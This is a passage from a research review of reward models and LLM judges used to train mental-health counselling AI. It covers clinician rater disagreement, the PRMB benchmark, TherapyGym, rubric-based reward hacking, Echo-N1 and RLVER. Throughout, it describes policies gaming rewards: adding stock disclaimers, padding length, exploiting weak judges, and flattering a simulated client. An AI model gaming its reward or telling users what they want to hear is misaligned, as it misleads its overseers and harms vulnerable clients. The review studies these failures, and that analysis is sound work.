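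Language models wrote the candidate replies, and GPT-4o scored them against the principles. The higher-scoring reply in each pair became the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 point, leaving 34,329 for training and 2,324 for testing. Two psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs, about half a per cent of the total, and Zhang and colleagues report that the dataset matches professional preferences.

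So the therapists checked a sample of the rankings but did not produce them. The check covered only pairs that GPT-4o had rated as clearly different, and gives no information about the closer pairs that the filter removed.

The filter also affects the reward model's accuracy. The model picked the preferred reply in about 98 per cent of the test pairs, but GPT-4o had labelled those pairs too. The figure therefore shows that a smaller model can reproduce GPT-4o's clear preferences almost perfectly, including any that a therapist would reject.

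The best policy trained on this data beat GPT-4o in 87 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4o again as the judge. Because GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, the win rate measures how well the policy learned to satisfy GPT-4o and is not a held-out measure of counselling. The result does show that training had a strong effect, since any tendency of GPT-4o to favour its own writing would have worked against the policy. When the replies were matched for length, the win rate fell to 77 per cent, so length accounts for about a quarter of the policy's margin above 50 per cent.

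### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians would give more dependable labels, using three certified psychiatrists. The team wrote messages from imaginary users that varied in clinical severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Each message risked prompting a particular harmful response, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with a delusion or encouraging avoidance. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

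The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on other examples. Each then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which reply.

The main statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which here estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies, rather than from differences between raters or from error. Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor.

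| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean rating, A | Mean rating, B | Mean rating, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
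| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor falls in the poor range for a single rater, and averaging the three raises most of them only to "fair".

These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. An ICC can be low because raters disagree or because the replies differ little in quality. The mean harm ratings are all close to 4 or above, which means little or no harm in the published rubric, so the replies did not vary much on this measure. This version of the ICC also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, even if a strict rater and a lenient one rank the replies in the same order.

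Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. It was 0.602 points for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for replies to suicidal users, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point. The extreme cases are more worrying, because seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm.

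Disagreement also depended on which model had written the reply. GPT-5's replies caused the most disagreement about boundaries (0.921) but the least about harm. This matters for reinforcement learning because the policy's style changes as it trains, so clinicians who agreed about its early replies may disagree about its later ones.

### Why rater C gave so many twos

The boundaries factor measures how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI system and advises professional help when needed. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies, or 92 per cent, a score of 2. Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2.

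Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was −0.203 for this factor. Alpha can be negative because raters use different parts of the scale, so this value doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, two ratings of the same reply always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set match about half the time. Alpha is then strongly negative, even though neither rater has ranked any reply above another. C's almost constant 2s could produce much of the negative value in the same way.

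The follow-up interviews explain the 2s better than the statistic does. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Each psychiatrist had a broader outlook behind such judgements:

- Rater A put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it offered little therapeutically.
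- Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe reply could still fail if it was so cold or generic that the person closed the chat.
- Rater C stressed culture and development. A reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and the system knows nothing of how isolated the user is or whom they could turn to.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that more calibration would not remove it. They argue that longer discussion might produce agreement, but only because the raters had conformed to the group. The boundaries ratings fit this account well. It is harder to extend to the other factors because no psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with their own earlier scores. The interviews also came after the ratings, so some of the explanations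 may be rationalisations.

Jafari and colleagues may also have misread C's harm ratings. In their rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so if C followed it, C's high scores mean that C saw less harm in the replies than the other two raters did, while finding them the least adequate on most other factors. C could hold both views, but Jafari and colleagues interpret the high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm, and so describe C as consistently strict.

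The raters also lacked information about the client. B pointed out that each had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and might imagine somebody different. Two psychiatrists with the same clinical view could therefore disagree about whether to tell the client who dreads tomorrow's presentation to stay at home, because they picture different histories of avoidance.

### What a reward model learns from an average

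Suppose a developer averages A's 4 and C's 2. Under the rubric, a 4 means the reply clearly states the system's role and recommends professional care where warranted, while a 2 means it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. The average, 3, means the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, which is not how either psychiatrist judged it.

Averaging has a different effect when the reward model learns from comparisons. If C gives two replies a 2 each, C's rating lowers both averages equally and doesn't affect which ranks higher. C, the strictest rater, therefore has no influence on how 92 per cent of the replies rank against each other. C can affect a comparison only if it includes at least one of the other 28 replies. Based on C's overall mean, C gave those replies about 3.6 on average, which raised their three-rater average by roughly half a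 point compared with a 2.

This gives the policy an easy way to gain reward. Suppose a reply to the client who drinks on weeknights suggests talking to a doctor, and it gets 4 from A, 4 from B and 2 from C, an average of 3.3. If the policy adds a stock sentence saying that it is an AI and not a professional, C's score might rise to 4 and the average to 4.0. B might find the reply colder and take a point off for empathy, but that lowers the empathy average by only 0.33. If the reward adds the factors together, the sentence still raises the total, and it does so again for every other client. C wanted the reminder because the system can't know the user's circumstances, and the stock sentence doesn't change that.

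Pooling votes instead of ratings loses information too. If two of three clinicians prefer reply *a*, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The gap is the same if all three slightly prefer *a* and choose it two times in three, or if two are certain that *a* is better and the third is certain that it is dangerous. A reward model trained only on the pooled choices can't distinguish mild agreement from a serious objection. Reinforcement learning then favours the majority's style for every client, and only the KL penalty and any competing reward terms limit this effect.

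Adding raters would make the average more stable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, raising the ICC to 0.75 would take about 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. But the formula assumes that differences between raters are noise around a shared value. If the psychiatrists have different standards, a larger panel gives a precise estimate of that panel's mix of standards.

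Adding factors to a reward may help less than it seems. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so the raters barely distinguished them, and a reward that sums both mostly counts the same judgment twice. Empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901 for B but 0.051 for C.

### A benchmark on which clinicians agree

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher agreement among clinicians. It tests whether existing reward models can recognise good replies over a long course of CBT. It contains 118 cases of six sessions each, drawn from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and a synthetic dataset called DiaCBT. Each of its 13,893 prompts gives a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchanges.

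The preferred reply is what the counsellor said in the source case. Zhou and colleagues produced the rejected replies by prompting language models to add subtle flaws based on 21 kinds of negative experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. They also removed replies of very different length and pairs in which the rejected reply was obviously bad.

Three licensed CBT practitioners each chose between the two replies in 200 pairs. They picked the intended reply 86, 92 and 94 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 84 per cent of the pairs.

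Zhou and colleagues then tested 16 reward models in two ways. In the pairwise test, a model had to rank the counsellor's reply above one flawed reply. In the best-of-N test, it had to rank that reply above all four alternatives.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, prompted as a judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
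| GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% |

No model exceeded 86.5 per cent on pairs or 73.4 per cent on best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues take the drop between the two tests as a sign that pairwise accuracy overstates how well reward models work. But some drop is inevitable, because random guessing succeeds half the time on a pair and a fifth of the time with five candidates. A model that was right on 86.5 per cent of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the best reply above all four alternatives 56 per cent of the time, so the Llama model's 67 per cent is higher than expected from its pairwise score alone. Best-of-N is still the more relevant figure for training, where the reward model has to rank a group of replies.

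GPT-4o-mini's best-of-N accuracy fell to 57.8 per cent when it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, but rose to 65.8 per cent when it was given retrieved material on CBT.

The models were worse at detecting harm that builds up over time. Averaged over six leading models, pairwise accuracy was 85.8 per cent for misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging the client, and 79.4 per cent for negative effects of treatment, such as loss of hope. In the best-of-N test, accuracy differed much less between the broad groups, ranging from 65 to 68 per cent. But even the strongest models often scored below 65 per cent on specific categories, such as increased problems after therapy.

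Even those scores apply to single replies. A language model was told to write something that might reflect worsening problems, but no client actually got worse. A reward model could learn to spot such replies and still miss a long series of pleasant ones that together teach a client to avoid giving presentations.

The benchmark also uses the source case as the right answer, so an alternative might be as good as the original, or better, and still count as wrong. In cases from DiaCBT, the preferred reply is synthetic, so it isn't a record of clinical practice. Where a human wrote the preferred reply and a model wrote the rejected one, a reward model might score well by recognising human prose.

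The rejected replies in PRMB contain deliberate flaws, so PRMB measures how well a reward model spots planted mistakes. During training, the reward model more often has to compare several replies from the same policy, without deliberate flaws. PRMB's accuracy figures may not carry over to that task.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether PRMB predicts performance in use. They had each reward model choose the best of 16 new replies, then compared the chosen reply with the counsellor's using BERTScore, which measures similarity of wording and meaning. The PRMB ranking correlated at 0.70 with the BERTScore ranking, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench2, a general benchmark. The reported p-values correspond to only nine reward models, too few to show that PRMB is the better predictor. Because PRMB and the BERTScore test both use the counsellor's words as the standard, the correlation also doesn't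 show that the chosen replies were better counselling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

### How both results can hold

The practitioners' 84 per cent and the psychiatrists' low ICCs are compatible because the two groups answered different questions. Two further studies help show which differences matter.

| Study | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
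|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Sincere replies from four models, rated 1 to 5 on eight factors | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Which of two replies was better, when one had a planted flaw | All three agreed on 84% |
| Bentley and colleagues | Simulated conversations, rated against detailed suicide-risk criteria | Alpha 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Revised replies, classed as adequate or inadequate | 96% exact agreement |

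The practitioners agreed far more often than chance would predict. Three raters being unanimous on 84 per cent of pairs corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, which is high, assuming both replies in a pair are equally likely to be chosen.

The form of the question matters more, because differences in strictness don't affect a choice between two replies. A and C could differ by 2 points on each reply and still agree on which one is better. The planted flaw also gave the practitioners something to find, while the psychiatrists often had to grade several reasonable replies. The practitioners all worked in CBT and saw a summary of the client's history, but the psychiatrists had different orientations and saw only a single message. No one has given the same clinicians both tasks, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

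A coarse scale can make agreement look better than it is. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) had three licensed clinicians rate 267 replies from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. When the team reduced the ratings to adequate or inadequate, exact agreement was 96 per cent. But a system had already revised the replies, and by one clinician's ratings only 1 to 1.5 per cent of the scores were still at 3 or below. If scores of 3 or below counted as inadequate, three raters who rated replies as inadequate at random at that rate would also agree 96 or 97 per cent of the time.

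Detailed criteria are a more convincing way to get experts to agree, even on suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health to judge 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians judging each. The clinicians used a 30-item form that listed what to look for, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave specific crisis resources. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three raters agreed on 74.7 per cent of the ratings.

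This weakens the idea that clinicians can't agree about high-risk replies. But part of the agreement comes from decisions the rubric's developers had already made. On boundaries, for example, the rubric classes failing to remind the user that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal with low potential for harm, so a rater who follows it doesn't have to choose between A's view and C's. The six clinicians also shared an employer, trained together and received feedback during the study. When two of them disagreed, the most common split, in 27.5 per cent of cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

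Expert agreement on clear cases may not carry over to the close ones a reward model has to judge. PsyCoPref leaves out pairs of replies whose GPT-4o scores were within a point of each other, and PRMB compares good replies with deliberately flawed ones. Well into training, a policy mostly produces replies that are close in quality, and nobody has shown that experts agree on how to rank those.

### Keeping the disagreement

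Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring the reliability of each factor before combining ratings, and averaging only the ratings for factors that are reliable enough. If this rule were applied strictly, none of the factors in their own data would qualify, because single-rater reliability was below 0.40 for every factor. The rule would be more useful with criteria like those of Bentley and colleagues, where some dimensions may pass and others fail.

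They also propose that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating. The dataset would then record that a safety-first clinician gave a 4 and a culturally oriented one a 2, instead of only their average, 3. Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, could use such data. It predicts how individual annotators would respond and lets the developer choose whose predictions count. A crisis line might give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits acute risk. The developer still has to decide between conflicting views, but does so openly instead of hiding the decision in an average.

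That works less well for a general assistant, whose next user may be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a system could switch outlook based on signals in the conversation, but they consider this an open problem. A reward model would also need rankings from several clinicians with each outlook. With only one safety-first psychiatrist, it couldn't distinguish that outlook from the psychiatrist's own habits.

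A developer could instead make disagreement lower the reward, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of the experts' scores from their mean. A reply scored 4, 4 and 2 has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so its reward would be 2.4. A reply that every expert scored 3 would get a higher reward of 3. This method gives more weight to a minority who see a danger, but it also favours bland replies that nobody objects to, including the cold and generic ones that B feared would end the conversation.

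Jafari and colleagues also want to use disagreement after training, so that contested cases, such as suicide, self-harm and psychosis, trigger more cautious behaviour or review by a person. But a cautious system that ends a supportive conversation and refers the user elsewhere may do most harm to people who can't afford or reach professional care. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, caregivers and peer supporters may have different standards from psychiatrists, and they expect that including these groups would increase disagreement.

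## Can a language model judge sessions in the clinician's place?

Detailed criteria helped Spring Health's clinicians agree about suicide risk, and an LLM judge can apply written criteria to thousands of sessions in a few hours. But the judge's scores are useful for training only if they still match clinicians' ratings after a policy has learned to raise those scores. Huang and colleagues at Stanford tested this with their training system, TherapyGym. Their results are the strongest evidence in this field that a proxy and independent clinical ratings can rise together.

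### From a simulated client to a reward

Each session starts from a client profile containing a personal history, core beliefs (for example, that the client is worthless), typical thoughts and ways of coping. Huang and colleagues expanded 106 profiles to 13,093 with a synthetic data method. During training, the small language model Gemma3-4B plays the client and writes at most three sentences per message, while the policy, Qwen3-4B, plays the therapist. A session has five messages from each side, which the team equates with 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

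Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reads the whole session and scores the 11 skills of the CTRS from 0 to 6. It also checks for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily functioning. The reward uses nine of the skills:

R = Σ w_i · (CTRS_i / 6) − Σ λ_j · F_j

Here F_j is 1 if safety failure *j* occurred and 0 otherwise. Every skill weight w_i is 1 and every penalty λ_j is 0.1.

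Taken literally, these weights add 0.17 for one more point on one skill and subtract only 0.10 for one more safety failure, so the extra point outweighs the failure. But the published reward curves run on a scale that ends at 0.7, and a sum over nine skills could reach 9, so the code probably averages the skills. In that case, one more point on one skill adds less than 0.02, and a safety failure cancels out more than five such points.

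Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 made training unstable. Huang and colleagues note that these penalties often made the reward negative, but that alone should not destabilize training, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The instability more likely arose because the safety flags then outweighed the skills in most comparisons.

GRPO compares four sessions with the same client. Each advantage now applies to a whole session, so a clumsy question in a good session is reinforced along with the rest. The main run used 17,920 judged sessions and cost about $700, most of it for the judge.

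### How closely the judge follows clinicians

Two licensed practitioners trained in CBT rated 116 sessions in which various language models played the therapist. Both rated 23 of the sessions, and their agreement on those (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.23 for guided discovery to 0.72 for pacing.

On the nine rewarded skills, the judge's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The two clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other, so the judge agreed with the clinicians nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

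That result depends on the model and the prompt. o3-mini averaged 0.44. When its prompt included examples of each skill, its ranking for understanding the client had a slight negative correlation with the clinicians' (−0.13). Claude's average fell to 0.24 when the prompt contained whole rated sessions, according to the February 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues.

The preprint also reported that the judge was 99 per cent accurate on safety. The revised paper replaces this figure with counts showing that the judge caught 61 of the 71 failures clinicians had marked but raised 68 false alarms, for an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Huang and colleagues defend this balance on the grounds that missing a real failure does more harm than raising a false alarm. That is a good argument for a screening tool, but in training a false alarm also lowers the reward for a session that clinicians consider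 safe. A policy might learn to avoid false alarms by mentioning crisis support to every client, though nobody has reported this.

Others had already labelled 133 sessions led by human counsellors as high or low quality. Given one session of each kind, the judge would score the high-quality one higher 93 per cent of the time.

### Leaving guided discovery out of the reward

Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques from the reward because the clinicians agreed too little about them. But the estimates of agreement are rough because they come from only 23 sessions. The 95 per cent interval for guided discovery runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so it may be as reliable as some of the skills they kept. The cutoff also separated skills with nearly equal agreement, since they dropped the application of CBT techniques at 0.35 and kept interpersonal effectiveness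 at 0.37. The preprint set the cutoff at 0.4, which would now exclude interpersonal effectiveness as well.

In guided discovery, the therapist asks questions that help clients reach their own conclusions. It is one of the few CTRS skills that directly protect a client's autonomy. If the reward doesn't score it, a policy loses no reward by telling the client the conclusion, which is also quicker in a session with five therapist messages.

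In one published session, a client who is anxious about intimacy says that letting their guard down feels like risking everything. The trained model replies that this is catastrophising, "assuming the worst without evidence". The paper's annotations credit the reply with identifying an automatic thought and giving a CBT rationale. But the model had never asked what happened when the client trusted someone before, so it had no basis for saying the client lacked evidence.

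On average, however, the judge's score for guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the policy was not rewarded for this skill. The score also rose above 0.7 with two client simulators that the team had not used in training. Asking about a client's thoughts probably also helps with rewarded skills, such as focusing and collaboration. The higher scores are good evidence that the policy learned more than the nine rewarded skills. But they came from the same judge, clinicians agreed least on guided discovery, and the published clinician ratings cover only the nine rewarded skills.

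### Did clinicians see the improvement?

The two clinicians rated 20 sessions from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Their average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory. The preprint gave 0.10 and 0.60. Other raters also scored the trained model higher:

| Who rated | Sessions before and after | Score before | Score after |
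|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training judge | 20 and 20 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Two clinicians on the team | 20 and 20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One outside clinician | 10 and 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 30 and 30 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 and 30 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The average rate of safety violations across the four categories also fell, from 0.38 to 0.20 in the clinicians' ratings and from 0.38 to 0.13 in the judge's. One would expect a larger drop in the judge's ratings if the policy had partly learned to satisfy the judge, but with so few sessions the difference may be due to chance.

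When the team trained a model without the safety penalty, its skill score from the judge still rose to 0.53, but its violation rate was 0.43. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model gamed the skill rewards. It averaged 1.7 failures per session, compared with 1.5 for the untrained model, so the result is only weak evidence that skill training makes a model less safe. The comparison shows more clearly that CBT scores can improve without the model becoming safer. The model trained with the penalty averaged 0.5 failures per session and had a higher skill score than the one trained without it.

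The clinicians' ratings make it unlikely that the policy had merely exploited quirks in Claude's scoring. However, both clinicians are co-authors, and although they weren't told which model had written a session, a sudden appearance of agendas and homework may have given it away. The outside clinician had no part in developing TherapyGym, but the reported standard deviation of this clinician's ratings across the ten untrained sessions is 0.012, or less than one point out of 54. Either the clinician gave almost every session the same total or the figure is not a standard deviation.

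The untrained model also had a low starting score, because its prompt only told it to be a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise. In a separate comparison, the team used the judge's feedback to improve the prompt and left the model unchanged. This raised the skill score from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 after reinforcement learning. Changing the prompt alone therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain, perhaps because much of the gain came from making the scale's criteria explicit.

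All the clients were simulated. A person who read 40 of their conversations matched each one to the correct profile from a set of ten, which shows that the simulator follows its profiles. It may also mean that simulated clients reveal their problems more plainly than real ones do. Since no client returned for a second session, the model could earn points for assigning homework that no client would do.

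The most important limit is that the clinicians rated sessions on the CTRS, the same scale the reward used. They could notice if the judge credited a skill that wasn't there, but they couldn't tell from their scores whether a high-scoring session helped the client. Studies of human therapists leave the link between CBT competence and outcome in dispute.

### How a policy games a rubric

These two possible failures, a judge that misapplies the criteria and criteria that leave something out, also occur outside counselling. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured them separately. The team, from the company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0), and the reward was the weighted share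 of criteria met:

R = Σ w_k · g_k / Σ w_k

Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics but never supplied rewards. Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

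| Training judge | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This was hard to predict from the judge's accuracy before training. When grading the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all criteria. The two percentages have different bases, but the contrast is consistent with an optimiser finding and repeating whatever the judge wrongly accepts. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

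Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. The counselling examples here are hypothetical:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion that has several parts (36 per cent). A rubric might ask the counsellor to acknowledge the client's dread and ask about the opening slide, and the judge gives credit for the acknowledgement alone.
- It treats something unstated as if it were there (35 per cent). A reply that expresses concern might get credit for asking directly about suicidal thoughts.
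- It checks the topic but not the specific requirement (29 per cent). A breathing exercise might pass as a plan to test a feared prediction.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. TherapyGym's published annotations appear to contain a similar error. One indicator of agenda setting requires the therapist to ask what the patient wants from the session. In the annotations, the trained model meets this indicator by saying, "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support," even though it doesn't ask the patient anything there. These annotations only illustrate the results and did not affect the clinicians' scores.

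Incomplete criteria remained a problem even with a stronger judge. After training with that judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 per cent when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

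Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics usually list. About 90 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to errors or things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Their evidence for this cause is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the rubric-free verdicts also came from language models.

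TherapyGym's reward has a similar bias toward doing more. It rewards nine things a therapist does, and three of its four safety penalties are for leaving something out. The fourth is for giving medical advice. The CTRS offers some protection because its higher scores depend on how well the therapist does something, and the limit of five messages leaves little room for padding. But no clinician compared the sessions without the scale and said which would have helped the client more, and it was this kind of comparison that exposed the problem in medicine.

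Adding up scores on separate criteria gives models another way to game the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reply missing a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. For example, a counsellor could fail to ask about suicidal thoughts and make up the points with a neat agenda and a summary.

### Which of a judge's biases matter?

A judge's general leniency cancels out in GRPO, so a bias matters only if it differs between replies in the same group. In the TherapyGym comparison, o3-mini scored the untrained sessions more than twice as high as Claude did, but both judges scored the trained sessions higher than the untrained ones.

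Some evidence suggests that language-model judges of counselling aren't lenient overall. In *PsychAgent* (2026), Gemini-3's average scores were 0.022 and 0.043 below those of two human raters. But the gap varied between the models being judged. Compared with the first rater, Gemini-3 scored two counselling models slightly higher and a third 0.170 lower. If the gap depends on a model's style, a policy can gain reward by moving towards the style the judge scores more highly.

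Length is the best-known example. In tests of speech models, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for people. In counselling the evidence is mixed. Length explained part of the PsyCoPref policy's wins over GPT-4o, but TherapyGym's judge did not reward it in a direct test on 320 sessions. When the team lengthened and smoothed two or three therapist messages in each session, the average score went from 0.232 to 0.227. Inserting CBT terms more than tripled their number, but the average score was 0.228.

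This may be because the CTRS rates specific acts, whereas a judge choosing the better of two replies relies on an overall impression, which length can sway. The test rules out only these crude edits, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that tries thousands of sessions may find subtler ones.

Judges seem least dependable on safety. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found none of three frontier models reliable enough to grade the safety of mental-health conversations, and warns against averaging their scores. Disagreement between judges shows which cases are difficult, but only a psychologist's ratings can show which judge is closer to right. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a paper on replies to users with psychosis, cites an earlier study in which general-purpose judges hardly agreed with human raters. The paper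 suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused the low agreement, which fits the better results with detailed rubrics.

A judge may also miss the same errors as the model it scores. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a GPT-based judge could give high marks to clinical text from another GPT model for this reason. TherapyGym reduces this risk by using models from three different families as its therapist, client and judge.

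In ordinary training, several biases act at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge and track when the policy begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

### A judge that reasons before it scores

Some developers train their own judge instead of prompting a general model. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the company NatureSelect describe doing this for a companion model, which chats as a friend would. They had first asked leading general models whether each message came from a person or a machine, and rewarded the policy when the answer was a person. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange messages that the judge classified as human. On a test set, the general models were right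 only 42 to 51 per cent of the time.

The replacements are generative reward models, language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The empathy judge infers from the conversation what this particular user is likely to want, then compares the policy's reply with a reference answer of medium quality. It gives 1 point if the reply is better and 0 otherwise. A second judge gives 1 point if the reply seems human.

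Zhang and colleagues compared several reward models on labelled test sets and then trained policies with them. In both pairs below, the model with slightly lower test accuracy worked better in training:

| Reward model | Test accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness judge that sees only the reply | 91% | Replies sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation |
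| Human-likeness judge that also sees the conversation | 89% | Replies balanced naturalness and coherence better |
| WorldPM, which outputs a single empathy score | 98% | Replies grew until they reached the length limit |
| Generative empathy judge | 93% | Reward rose steadily, without runaway length |

WorldPM had learned from pairs in which the preferred answer was usually longer, so length helped it predict preferences on the test set, where nobody was trying to exploit it. A policy that could choose the length of its answers could raise its reward by making them longer.

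It is less clear whether written reasoning protected the generative judge, because the judge also used reference answers and 1-or-0 scores. Each of these delayed gaming when the team added it to WorldPM. With a reference answer, gaming began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. The stable run also included the reward for sounding human, which may have discouraged very long replies. And the curves for reward and length could stay smooth even if the policy had found some other weakness in the judge.

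A prompted language model judged the final model better than the original Qwen3-32B in 80 per cent of comparisons. On the company's own test of recall, consistency and common sense in conversation, the final model scored 35 per cent and the original 45 per cent. The imitation stage lowered the score to 29 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.

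## What happens when the client's own reaction is the reward?

A client knows things about a session that an LLM judge may not be able to tell from the transcript, such as whether the counsellor guessed their feelings correctly. Since counselling is meant to help clients feel better, their own reaction also seems closer to the goal than an empathy classifier's score. It is cheap to collect, because people who use a chat service press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without being paid.

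A training run needs thousands of conversations, and an untrained policy may say harmful things in many of them, so researchers often start with a simulated client.

### A client with a mood score

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) uses a simulated client's mood as the reward. Its simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, plays the client from a script containing a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

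After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 works through a fixed series of questions about what the supporter meant, whether the reply suits the hidden intention, and how the client would feel. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points, and writes the client's next message in the new mood. The reward for the conversation is

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score at the end.

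Suppose a client has quarrelled with their sister and secretly wants to hear that it wasn't their fault. Four conversations end with scores of 90, 70, 70 and 50, so under GRPO the advantages before scaling are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. If the policy took the client's side in the first conversation and asked how the sister might tell the story in the fourth, training favours taking the client's side.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones. They used PPO and GRPO, each with and without written reasoning before each reply. In the table, a failure is a conversation that ends with a score below 10.

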